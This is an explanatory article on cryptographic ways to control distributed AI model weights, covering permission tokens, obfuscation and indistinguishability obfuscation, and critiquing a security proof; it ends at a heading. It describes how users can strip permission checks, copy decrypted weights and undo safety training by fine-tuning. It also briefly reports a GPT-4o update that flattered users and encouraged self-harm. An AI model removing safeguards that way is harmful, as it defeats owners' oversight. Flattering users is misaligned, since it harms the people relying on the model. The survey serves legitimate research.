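# Cryptographic control over the use of distributed AI model weights

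## The problem of controlling a model that runs on someone else's computer

Research on cryptographic control over AI models aims to let a developer give out a trained model and still decide who gets accurate answers from it. Ordinarily, anyone who holds a readable copy of a model can run it, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no technical means of stopping them. Most of the methods researchers have proposed for changing this predate today's language models. They include program obfuscation, which rewrites software so that its workings stay hidden, and several ways of computing on encrypted data.

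A language model has an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the learned numbers (often many billions of them) that those operations use. Training, a long and expensive computation over huge amounts of text, produces the weights. Inference means running the finished model: software turns a prompt into numbers, combines these with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. The architecture is usually public or easy to work out from the file, so anyone who has the weights in readable form effectively has the model. The owner is the party that trained the model and wants to control it, and the user is the party that runs it or wants to.

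### Hosted services and open weights

Most commercial models are offered as a hosted service. The weights stay on the owner's servers, and users send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The owner can charge for each request, screen prompts, close accounts and withdraw a flawed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

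This arrangement makes the user dependent on the model's owner. Prompts leave the user's premises, and the user can neither check which model produced an answer nor stop the owner from changing the model. Owners also retire models. GPT-5, o3 and the versions of them that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data, are due to stop accepting ordinary API requests on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Google chose to reroute requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so existing code keeps working but the answers change.

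Access can also depend on a dispute between companies. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had just bought. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that one reason was Elon Musk's admission in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, which hosting had not prevented. Cursor kept the models because the negotiation succeeded. OpenAI extended the access on 12 November, the day of the planned cut-off, and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

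With open weights, the owner publishes the file and users run it on their own machines. Prompts stay private, the model changes only if the user changes it, and the user can build on it. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report, Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would look into phasing out Chinese models. The decision was Cursor's because Moonshot cannot recall a file that others have downloaded.

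Releasing the weights brings severe losses for the owner. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable any filter that comes with the weights, and can undo the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Nobody can monitor use centrally. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote, and OpenAI can do nothing like the GPT-4o reversal for it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML* (short for "open-access, monetizable, loyal"), add that the owner loses any dependable way of earning money from the model. They propose a third arrangement, in which everyone may download the model but each use needs the owner's permission.

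### The governance motive

Safety is another reason to want this control, besides income. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should give people controlled interaction with an AI system instead of the system itself. A file of weights is both information that people can read and copy and a tool that they can use. Debates about responsible publication had focused on which information to release, but Shevlane objected that no amount is right, because a user who knows enough to do good things with a model also knows enough to do harm with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about offensive outputs and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot.

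Structured access calls for controls on use (who may use the system, and for what) and on modification and reproduction, because a user who can modify the system will remove the controls on use. Shevlane considered hosted services much better suited to both kinds of control. He called local deployment an "uphill struggle", but accepted that some systems, such as self-driving cars, cannot rely on a network connection. He listed licence keys, obfuscation and encrypted weights as measures a developer might try when deploying locally.

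*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) considers cases where no single party should control the model. Under what it calls shared model governance, training or inference can go ahead only if several parties all agree. State-backed institutes from different countries might want this for a joint project. One possible method is to encrypt the model so that reading its results requires every party's private key. The paper also suggests, as a hypothetical, that a provider could reserve dual-use capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, for people who prove their identity, for instance as certified security professionals.

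By 2026 the need for control looked more pressing, but hopes for cryptography had become modest. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months, so a dangerous capability that appears in a hosted model may soon be available for download. One of the intermediate steps they mention before a full release is cryptographic. The developer publishes an encrypted model but keeps the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it, so every prompt has to pass through the developer's API. They expect this method to be useful in niche applications at best, because existing frameworks can in practice handle tens of millions of weights, while current language models have billions.

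### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption uses a key, a secret string of random bits, to turn data into a ciphertext that looks like noise to anyone without the key. It relies on computational hardness, meaning that an attack exists in principle but would take impossibly long. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Faster attacks than trial and error might exist, so for many schemes cryptographers prove that breaking the scheme would mean solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The scheme's security then depends on the assumption that no efficient solution exists.

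A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature on a new message without the private key is computationally infeasible.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies encryption and signatures to weight files. Its format encrypts each weight matrix under its own random key, then encrypts those keys under a master key. A signature on the file's header exposes tampering. The owner can put the file on a public website because nobody can use the weights without the master key. A separate server, the key broker, releases that key only to users who meet the owner's conditions.

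This protects the weights well against the adversary Zhu and colleagues have in mind, a thief with full access to the file but no access to the keys. It works less well against a paying customer, whose software needs the key to run the model. Multiplying a prompt by weights under ordinary encryption gives a scrambled result, so the software must first decrypt the weights into memory, where a user who controls the machine can copy them. The broker can refuse to release the key but cannot take it back afterwards. The format includes rules for the loading software to check on the user's computer, but the user can edit that software.

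Controlling a customer's use of a model therefore has to start from the harsher assumption that the customer can read, run, alter and test every part of what the owner sends. Cryptographers call this white-box access.

### A lock that the user can delete

Suppose that the owner demands a separate permission for every prompt. A simple way of arranging this uses nothing beyond a standard signature scheme:

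1. The user computes h(x), a short fingerprint of the prompt x, and sends it to the owner. With a suitable h the fingerprint does not give the prompt away.
2. The owner, if willing, signs the fingerprint with the private key k and sends back p = σ(h(x), k), where σ is the signing procedure. The string p is the permission token.
3. The user gives x and p to the distributed program, which checks p against h(x) with the owner's public key.
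4. If the check succeeds, the program runs the model on x. Otherwise it returns an error.

The user cannot forge a signed token, and cannot reuse an old one for a new prompt because the new prompt has a different fingerprint. But the check does not protect the model, because the file holds the complete model in plain form alongside the checking routine and an instruction that acts on the result. As Cheng and colleagues observe, an attacker with white-box access can find and remove that instruction. This leaves the original model. The user could just as easily replace the owner's public key with their own and sign their own permissions, or load the weights into another inference program that has no check. None of these attacks requires breaking the cryptography. Encrypting the weights and unlocking them only after a successful check brings back the earlier problem, because after one valid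 permission the readable weights are in the user's memory.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check must be part of the computation that produces the answer, so thoroughly mixed in that removing it would ruin the model. They call this verifier entanglement.

### The formal target

The 2025 revision of *OML* turns that idea into a definition. Let M be the original model and G the permission-gated one, which takes a prompt together with a token. Let d measure the distance between two outputs, and let T stand for the cost of a computation. When p is the valid token for x, and q is any invalid one, G should meet three conditions:

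- Fidelity: d(G(x, p), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility. With permission, the answer is almost the one that the original model would have given.
- Protection: d(G(x, q), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility. Without permission, the answer is well off.
- Overhead: T(G, (x, p)) ≤ (1 + ε_overhead) · T(M, x). An ε_overhead of 0.1 allows a slowdown of 10 per cent, and a design that runs a thousand times slower has an ε_overhead of 999.

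The choice of distance d matters a lot, and it is hard to choose well for language. Two good answers to the same question can have almost no words in common. An answer can also be far from M's and still be perfectly useful to an unauthorized user, so a large ε_robust does not by itself show that the lock withholds anything valuable.

A more basic gap is that the three conditions describe only the program as the owner shipped it, and the user can change it. The deletable signature check meets all three, since the output with a valid token is exactly M's, there is no output without one, and verifying a signature takes very little time. Cheng and colleagues therefore add two security games, a standard method in cryptography in which a scheme counts as secure if no efficient attacker wins more than a small fraction of the time. An efficient attacker may use randomness, and its running time may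 grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. In both games the attacker receives the whole of G, can inspect every weight and operation, and may obtain valid tokens for up to N prompts it chooses.

In the extraction game, the attacker then hands over a stand-alone model C. After receiving C, the referee draws a fresh prompt z for which the attacker never had a token. The attacker wins if C(z) lies within ε_utility of M(z). In the forgery game, the referee reveals z first, and the attacker must produce a token q for it. The attacker wins if G(z, q) lies within ε_utility of M(z), whether or not q is a proper signature.

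The signature check is secure in the forgery game but not in the extraction game, where the attacker deletes the check, hands over M itself and wins every time without requesting a single token. A design could also resist extraction but allow forgery, if its tokens follow a learnable pattern. Cheng and colleagues expect attackers to exploit such a pattern by collecting valid tokens and training a second network to imitate the owner's signing procedure. They also expect attackers to tamper with the running program so that the internal check accepts a bad token even though the file is intact.

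The extraction game favours owners more than it may appear to, because it counts a copy whose answers fall just outside ε_utility as a defeat for the attacker, even though many people would want that copy. The attacker also does not have to derive C from G. If a freely available model already answers 60 per cent of typical prompts as well as M does, the attacker can submit that model and win 60 per cent of the time, however well G is locked. The definition is therefore a meaningful test only for a model that is clearly better than the free ones.

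*OML* also states three theorems about the target: it is unattainable against attackers with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens, it is attainable in principle with a strong form of obfuscation, and it is attainable only while the owner limits the number of authorised answers. The tested version, OML 1.0, trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model so that the owner can later recognise an unlicensed copy and penalise whoever runs it. OML 1.0 is not designed to meet the target.

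### What one permission covers

The definition treats a model as taking one input and giving one output, but a language model usually runs many times to produce one answer. It produces text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word and are unrelated to permission tokens. Each pass through the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. Cheng and colleagues refer to permission for each "inference", which could mean a single pass or the whole answer, and a designer has to decide which.

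If it means a pass, the mathematics is simple, because each output is a list of probabilities and there are standard measures of how far apart two lists are. But the scheme would be slow and unreliable in use. The owner has to sign 500 fingerprints, and cannot sign them in advance because the input to each pass includes the token chosen after the previous one. If every exchange with the owner takes 50 milliseconds, the waiting alone adds up to 25 seconds, and if the connection drops, the answer stops partway through. Casper and colleagues see the same drawback in split deployment, where the owner's server keeps some of the model's layers and must communicate with the user's machine at every step of generation.

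A permission for a whole prompt needs only one signature, but the lock must distinguish a genuine continuation of the prompt from a false one. If it checks only the opening words, a user can get permission for a harmless request and then add a different question underneath. Putting the entire generation loop inside the locked program prevents this. The user supplies the prompt once, along with a number that fixes all the random choices, and receives the finished answer. However, this makes the locked computation about 500 times as long, a serious problem for any method whose overhead grows with the length of the computation.

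A permission for a conversation is looser still, because the owner signs it before the user has written most of the messages. The loosest kind covers everything a user submits. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), the owner issues each user a key and a credential, and the user submits both with every input. Such a scheme can keep out unauthorized users as long as customers don't share their credentials, but the owner can't approve or refuse individual prompts because the same credential accompanies all of them.

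## Program obfuscation and what it can hide

The signature check failed because the user could read the distributed program, find the check and remove it. Program obfuscation is meant to prevent this. An obfuscator turns a program into another that computes the same function but has unintelligible code. Programmers have long done this informally by renaming variables and tangling the order of instructions, which slows readers down but does not guarantee that they can't understand the code. Cryptographers wanted a definition precise enough to let them prove that a secret inside a program stays secret.

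### Virtual black-box obfuscation

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) formalised an ideal of obfuscation in which having a program's code reveals nothing more than running it on chosen inputs and seeing the outputs. With such obfuscation, someone who had found a fast way to factor large numbers could sell a program that uses the method for a narrower task without revealing the method.

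The definition applies to circuits, which are programs written out as networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. One pass of a language model can take this form. An algorithm O is a virtual black-box obfuscator if it meets three conditions for every circuit C:

- Functionality: O(C) computes the same function as C.
- Polynomial slowdown: |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|), where |C| is the size of the circuit and p is a fixed polynomial.
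- Virtual black-box property: for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S with |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ ν(|C|).

In the last condition, A reads the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit, a guess at some yes-or-no property of C. S gets only the size of C and C's outputs on inputs that S chooses. The error ν must be negligible, meaning that as |C| grows, ν shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/|C|.

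Barak and colleagues deliberately limited the attacker's output to one bit. An attacker that could output anything could output the obfuscated code itself, which is a working copy of the program. A simulator that can only query the program cannot produce a working copy if the function is hard to learn, so the definition would be trivially impossible to meet for such functions.

This kind of obfuscation would protect the secrets in a downloaded model as well as a hosted service does, but it would not stop anyone from copying the sealed program and passing it on. In a June 2026 essay, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described copying as the one thing that obfuscation cannot prevent on its own, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

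### Why no general obfuscator exists

The main theorem of Barak and colleagues is that no obfuscator can meet the definition for all programs. The proof uses two small programs. Pick two secret strings α and β at random, each k bits long. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and k zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program P as its input, runs P on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 if it is anything else. A third program, Z, always outputs k zeros. The argument compares what an attacker can do with queries and with code:

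1. Suppose that the attacker can only send queries to C and D. C returns zeros unless the attacker happens to guess α, and D returns 0 unless the attacker happens to submit a program that turns α into β. With k = 128, a trillion queries to C find α with a probability below one in 10²⁶. The attacker therefore cannot tell whether it is dealing with C or with Z.
2. Now give the attacker the obfuscated programs O(C) and O(D). It feeds the code of O(C) to O(D) as an input. Since O(C) still turns α into β, the output is 1.
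3. If the attacker has O(Z) in place of O(C), the same procedure gives 0, except in the one case in 2^k where β happens to be all zeros.
4. The attacker with code can thus tell C from Z almost every time, and no simulator with queries can. This contradicts the virtual black-box property.

The attack works no matter how well O scrambles the code, because the attacker does not try to read it. A program is a compact description of the function it computes, and the attacker can give that description to another program to run. An attacker with only query access has no such description to give.

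So far the attacker needs two programs, C and D. Barak and colleagues get the same result with one by combining them into a program F that takes an extra input bit. F behaves like C when the bit is 0 and like D when it is 1. Anyone who has the code of F can fix the bit either way and recover both programs.

For circuits, D has a fixed number of input bits, so the obfuscated version of C may be too long to fit. The repaired D takes small inputs instead. It gives out encryptions of the bits of α. Given two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, it returns an encryption of that gate's output. It also reveals α to anyone who submits an encryption of β. An attacker with the code of C can work through it gate by gate, using D to compute each gate on encrypted bits, until they have an encryption of β. This requires knowing C's gates, so an attacker who can only query C cannot start.

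In a further version of the result, the attacker recovers the complete source code from any program that computes the same function. Obfuscation remains impossible even if the obfuscator has unlimited time and must hide only a single bit, and even if the obfuscated program may err on each input with a small probability. Under standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, the result also holds when the programs are restricted to shallow circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on, much like a simple artificial neuron, so a general obfuscator for shallow neural networks is also impossible under these assumptions.

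None of this proves that a particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. A general obfuscator must work on every program, so one family of counterexamples is enough to rule it out, and Barak and colleagues call theirs "somewhat contrived". Some functions are trivial to obfuscate. If anyone can learn a function exactly from queries, the owner can publish the program that such a learner would produce, which reveals nothing more than the queries would. Nobody has shown that the weights of ordinary models behave like the programs in the proof. But an owner who wants this level of protection needs a separate argument that the particular program can be obfuscated. The usual security of its components is not enough, because Barak and colleagues also built signature schemes that are secure in normal use but whose private key anyone can extract from any program that signs with it.

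### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed weaker goals that the impossibility proof leaves open. The most important of them is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It keeps the requirement that the obfuscated program computes the same function, and replaces the virtual black-box property with a statement about pairs. Take any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input. Then every efficient attacker A must satisfy

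|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is a security parameter that the designer can raise and negl is a negligible function. The attacker may know both original circuits and still cannot tell which one the obfuscator started from.

For example, (x + 1)(x − 1) and x² − 1 are different instructions for the same calculation. After padding the shorter one with gates that do nothing, iO makes them look alike. The survey chapter *Indistinguishability obfuscation* calls this "pseudocanonicalization". A canonical form is a single standard version to which all equivalent versions reduce. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could find one by going through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputting the first that computes the right function. The result would depend only on the function and the size, so it would reveal nothing else about how the original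 was written. This search would take impossibly long for any interesting circuit, and the difficulty of iO is to get a similar effect efficiently.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) offers only a narrow guarantee for model weights. An engineer can reorder the neurons in one layer of a model, adjust the next layer to match, and get a different weight file that computes the same function (if the arithmetic is exact). iO would hide which of the two files the owner started with, but the owner has little reason to keep that secret. The guarantee does not cover two models that give different answers to even one prompt.

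Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that iO is nevertheless as good as efficient obfuscation can get. Let B be the best possible obfuscator for a circuit C, and pad C to the size of B(C). The padded C and B(C) now have the same size and compute the same function, so iO applied to one looks the same as iO applied to the other. Anyone who holds B(C) can run iO on it, so iO(B(C)) reveals nothing that B(C) did not already reveal. The same must then be true of iO applied to the padded C, which means that iO hides any secret B can hide.

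iO is "best-possible" only in comparison with other versions of the same program, so it does not guarantee that any particular secret is safe. For the programs of Barak and colleagues, every equivalent version reveals the source code, so the version iO produces does too. To show that iO protects a secret, a designer usually has to exhibit another program that computes the same function without containing the secret, or a chain of programs that leads to one. A permission-gated model needs its own argument of this kind.

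### From broken candidates to studied assumptions

For twelve years nobody had a plausible construction of iO for all circuits, until Garg and colleagues published one in 2013. It relied on multilinear maps, which encode hidden numbers so that anyone can add the encodings, multiply them a limited number of times, and test whether the final result is zero. Their obfuscator turns a program into a long sequence of pairs of encoded matrices. One bit of the input selects a matrix from each pair, and the zero test on the product of the selected matrices gives the program's output.

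The multilinear map was the weak point. No known version's security was based on a well-studied problem, and cryptanalysts found that a successful zero test revealed small leftover numbers as well as its result. They combined enough of these numbers to get equations about the hidden values, and the assumption behind the 2013 candidate turned out to be false.

Efficiency was the other problem. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that one early line of constructions turned a program of size s into one of size about s^10.92, which an improvement reduced to s⁵. For a program of size 1,000, this reduced the obfuscated size from roughly 10³³ to 10¹⁵. The efficiency of later constructions also depended on the length of the input, because a proof that two circuits are interchangeable normally has to cover every possible input, and each additional bit doubles the number of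 inputs. In 2022, Jain and Jin removed this exponential loss for circuits whose equivalence has a short formal proof. Ma, Dai and Shi then made the size of the obfuscated program nearly proportional to the size of the circuit and of that proof.

Implementers had to simplify obfuscators to get them to run. Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) built one of the matrix-chain type but left out the factors that stop an attacker from setting an input bit to 0 at one step and to 1 at another, so their version can handle only programs that read each input bit once. In another 2017 experiment, obfuscating the logical AND of 32 bits took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte file. The estimate for AES, a standard encryption routine, was 18 petabytes and about 272 years for one evaluation.

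The theoretical breakthrough came in 2020, when Jain, Lin and Sahai announced a construction that they published the following year. They proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four assumptions hold, each of which cryptographers had studied before:

- Learning with errors (LWE). An attacker receives many linear equations in secret numbers, modulo a prime, but each equation is off by a small random amount. Without the errors, school algebra solves the system. With them, nobody knows an efficient way of finding the secret.
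- Learning parity with noise (LPN), here also modulo a large prime. Most of the equations are exactly right, but a small fraction are completely wrong and the attacker does not know which.
- A pseudorandom generator in NC⁰. This is a function that stretches n random bits into noticeably more, about n^(1+τ) for some τ above zero. The output must look random although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
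- Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH). In two algebraic groups linked by a special kind of multiplication, an attacker who sees g, g^a and g^b cannot tell g^(ab) from a random element. This must hold in both groups.

The proof needs a strong form of these assumptions, which must hold even against attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially. Most cryptography assumes less, but this was still a great improvement on the multilinear maps. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) objected to breathless press coverage of the result but accepted that its assumptions "make real-world sense". By 2022 Jain, Lin and Sahai had a version that did not rely on LWE.

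A large quantum computer would break SXDH. This matters for a distributed model because a user can keep today's obfuscated file until such a machine exists. Researchers have therefore looked for constructions that use only lattice problems, such as LWE. Gay and Pass (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Circular Security*, start from the conjecture that certain encryption schemes remain secure when the attacker sees their keys encrypted in a cycle, each under the next. Others assumed that LWE stays hard when the attacker also receives carefully chosen hints. Hsieh, Jain and Lin report in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* that attacks then exposed structural weaknesses in several such assumptions, and they propose the replacement named in their title. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion,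 Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) cites a 2025 candidate that rests on another new assumption, called Equivocal LWE. iO from well-studied assumptions is therefore open to quantum attack, while the quantum-resistant candidates depend on assumptions that few people have yet tried to break.

### Releasing a fixed message when a condition is met

Much stronger results exist for one restricted kind of program, called a lockable or compute-and-compare program. It contains a function f, a target value t and a message m. On input x, it outputs m if f(x) equals t and nothing otherwise. In 2017 two teams independently showed how to obfuscate all such programs under the LWE assumption alone, provided that t looks random to someone who knows f. The obfuscated program then looks like one that a simulator could produce from only the sizes of f and m, so it hides f, t and m.

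This does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, although C and D are both programs of this kind. C compares its input with α and releases β. D computes P(α), compares it with β and releases a 1. Each is safe when the owner hands it out alone, because its target is random. Handing out both is unsafe because each contains the other's target.

An owner could try to use a lockable program for a model in two ways. The first is to make the weights the message that the program releases, or more efficiently the key to an encrypted weight file, and to give authorised users a secret input that opens the lock. The weights are strongly protected until someone first opens the lock, but that user then has the plain weights permanently, just as when a valid signature unlocks an encrypted weight file. The obfuscated program's only advantage over the signature scheme is that it hides the unlocking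 condition.

The other way is to make the model the function f. The weights then stay hidden even after the lock opens, but the user never sees f(x), the model's answer to the prompt. The program outputs either the fixed message or nothing. The fixed message could answer the prompt only if the owner had computed that answer beforehand, and then there would be no need to distribute the model.

Lockable obfuscation is useful when the aim is to hide the condition itself. *Lockable Obfuscation* (2022) applies it to attribute-based encryption, in which a user can decrypt a message only if their key fits the attributes attached to it. The technique hides those attributes from anyone not authorised to decrypt. Ordinary computers can run it in simple cases. One implementation for conjunctions, which test whether certain input bits have certain values, took 6.7 hours to obfuscate a 64-bit test and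 2.5 seconds to evaluate it.

### Diamond iO and its successors

Machina iO, a team within the Ethereum Foundation, is making the most active attempt to build general iO. Most constructions first build functional encryption, in which a special key reveals one chosen function of encrypted data, and then convert it into iO. The standard conversion runs the encryption procedure inside the decryption procedure once for every input bit, which takes an enormous amount of computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) addresses this bottleneck.

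Diamond iO replaces this recursion with matrix multiplication. The obfuscator encrypts the circuit's secrets, wraps them in a noisy encoding and publishes two matrices for each position in the input, one for 0 and one for 1. The user multiplies the encoding by one matrix per input bit. Each multiplication writes that bit into the encoding and changes the secret vector that protects it. The user then evaluates the circuit on the encoding and removes a mask to read the output. The secret vector must differ between inputs, because otherwise the user could subtract two inputs' encodings and recover the vector. Giving every input its own public matrices would also prevent this, but the obfuscated program would grow exponentially with the length of the input.

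Suegami and colleagues estimate that their method makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, so that it now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total evaluation time. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on functional-encryption decryption, which the new method still requires. They still describe iO as "far from practical". Their proof treats a hash function as an idealised random object. Besides ordinary LWE, it relies on two less tested assumptions: a version of evasive LWE, which is a hints assumption, and all-product LWE, which they introduced themselves.

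Two 2025 papers described attacks on versions of evasive LWE. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami argued that Diamond iO could avoid these attacks by adding a rounding step or by fixing one of its components in advance. Suegami also acknowledged that the software at that point supported only linear operations in the encrypted computation, lacked the step that turns the team's intermediate form of obfuscation into iO, and used parameters that might be too optimistic. It encrypted a single built-in key instead of a whole circuit, and the team could not prove one component secure.

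Even so, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO* in the podcast newsletter Zero Knowledge. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs would do the same job in a few bytes and hide the original circuit perfectly. The experiment is therefore useful only as a test of the obfuscation method.

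The team next aims to handle an input too long for such a table. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group to which the team belongs, scheduled obfuscation with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 in its roadmap, *Machina iO*. The roadmap listed the programme as 10 per cent complete, with the first step still in progress. For the Devcon conference, PSE planned either a demonstration at around that size or a concrete estimate of the resources it would need. According to Unchained, Buterin thought in June 2026 that conservative parameters still give running times longer than the lifetime of the universe. He compared the field to short cryptographic proofs of computation around 2010, before years of engineering made them usable, and thought that researchers with AI tools could now cut the running times by several orders of magnitude.

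Working code can also fail in ways that a security proof does not cover. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* describes how someone who started with no knowledge of the subject cracked an iO implementation that carried a cash prize.

### How far this is from a language model

A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 8 billion multiplications, and as many additions, to produce one token. If the weights are 8-bit numbers and each multiplication takes around 300 gates, one pass needs more than two trillion gates. The AES routine whose evaluation time was estimated at 272 years has roughly 30,000 gates. If a construction's output grows as s⁵, where s is the number of gates, two trillion gates would produce an object of size 10⁶¹ or more. Near-proportional growth would make the object far smaller but would not reduce the computation needed for each gate. It is also available only when there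 is a short formal proof that the circuits in the security proof are equivalent.

The input is also too long. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 17,000 bits. The Diamond iO experiment used a four-bit input, which is less than a quarter of one token, and the 64-bit input on the roadmap would hold three tokens.

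## Whether obfuscation can lock a model behind a permission

iO requires too much computation to use on language models today, but that could change. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an obfuscated permission check would protect a model if computation were not an obstacle. Their Theorem 2 states that if iO exists for the circuits that compute the model, and nobody can forge the owner's signatures, then some permission-gated model resists both extraction and forgery.

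### The gated circuit

The construction takes the signature check that a user could delete and obfuscates it together with the model. Let vk be the owner's public verification key. The circuit is:

- C(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature on h(x) under vk
- C(x, p) = Noise(x) otherwise

The owner publishes iO(C) and vk and keeps the private signing key. Noise can be any function that is easy to compute and gives useless answers, such as a fixed string. Users request tokens as before.

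The theorem assumes that iO exists for a class of circuits that includes C, and that an attacker who has seen valid signatures on messages of their own choice still cannot sign a new message. The proof also needs two unstated conditions. First, the fingerprint function h must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two prompts with the same fingerprint. Otherwise, a token for one prompt would also work for the other. Second, the output of Noise must rarely be close to that of M. If the model answers yes-or-no questions and Noise always returns "no", a user with an invalid token gets the right answer whenever that answer is "no".

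### The forgery argument

Suppose an attacker produces a token for a fresh prompt z and the published program then answers almost as M would. The obfuscated program computes the same function as C, so the token must have passed the signature check. The attacker has therefore signed h(z) without the private key, which contradicts the premise about signatures.

This argument is sound, but it relies only on obfuscation leaving the function unchanged. The signature check resists forgery even without obfuscation, so any benefit of obfuscation must appear in the extraction game.

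### The extraction argument

Here Cheng and colleagues compare two circuits. C₀ is the circuit above. C₁ is any differently written circuit for the same function, for instance one that weaves the verification into the model's computation. The proof has three steps:

1. C₀ and C₁ compute the same function, so after padding to equal size no efficient attacker can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁).
2. A procedure that strips the check from iO(C₀) and recovers M must work on iO(C₁) too, because otherwise its success or failure would tell the two apart.
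3. In C₁ the boundary between check and model is "obfuscated by construction", so the procedure cannot work there, which is a contradiction.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but step 3 assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. The proof doesn't show that a circuit exists from which nobody can extract M, and informally mixing a check into other code comes with no guarantee. If the procedure works equally well on iO(C₀) and iO(C₁), there is no contradiction, and the definition of iO is still satisfied.

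The argument does establish the weaker claim that if any circuit for the gated function resists extraction, then iO(C) with enough padding does too, because iO hides whatever the best possible obfuscator could hide. It does not show that such a circuit exists.

Replacing C with a circuit N that always returns noise and contains no weights would not finish the proof, because the guarantee of iO covers only circuits that agree on every input, including inputs that nobody can find. Every prompt x has a valid signature, whether or not the owner ever issues it, and given that signature C returns M(x) while N returns noise. Any circuit equivalent to C must also encode M, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible signature on every prompt and read off all of M's answers.

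The published proof is therefore a sketch with its main step missing.

### Differing-inputs obfuscation

A stronger notion, which Barak and colleagues proposed alongside iO, would supply much of that step. Differing-inputs obfuscation makes two circuits indistinguishable even when they compute different functions, provided that nobody can find an input on which they differ. In the usual definition, a random procedure generates two circuits C₀ and C₁ together with some auxiliary information aux. Suppose that every efficient attacker A has only a negligible chance of finding a differing input:

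Pr[A(C₀, C₁, aux) outputs an x with C₀(x) ≠ C₁(x)] ≤ negl(λ)

A differing-inputs obfuscator O must then satisfy, for every efficient attacker D,

|Pr[D(O(C₀), aux) = 1] − Pr[D(O(C₁), aux) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

An attacker needs a valid signature to find an input on which the gated circuit C and the always-noise circuit N differ. An attacker with no tokens cannot feasibly find such an input, so O(C) would look just like O(N), which holds no weights to extract. An attacker with even one token can tell C from N immediately, so the proof must instead compare C with a circuit that stores M's answers to the authorised prompts and returns noise for everything else. That circuit reveals nothing about M beyond those answers.

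The definition fixes everything the attacker knows in advance, but here the attacker requests tokens after receiving the program. Putting the signing key into aux would let the attacker answer their own requests, but it would also make differing inputs trivial to find. *On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) deals with this problem for an almost identical program. "Extractability obfuscation" is the paper's name for a slightly relaxed form of the differing-inputs notion. The paper's scheme encrypts a message m by obfuscating a program that takes a function f and a signature on f, and returns f(m) if the signature is valid. If m is the weights and f is "run the model on x", this program is the permission-gated circuit.

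The proof by Boyle and colleagues, which they call "somewhat subtle", needs a special signature scheme in which the key holder can delegate a second key that signs only messages meeting a chosen condition. The proof uses this second key to answer the attacker's requests without exposing a differing input. By comparison, Theorem 2 is meant to give similar protection from weaker obfuscation and ordinary signatures, with a proof of a few lines.

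### When ordinary iO is enough

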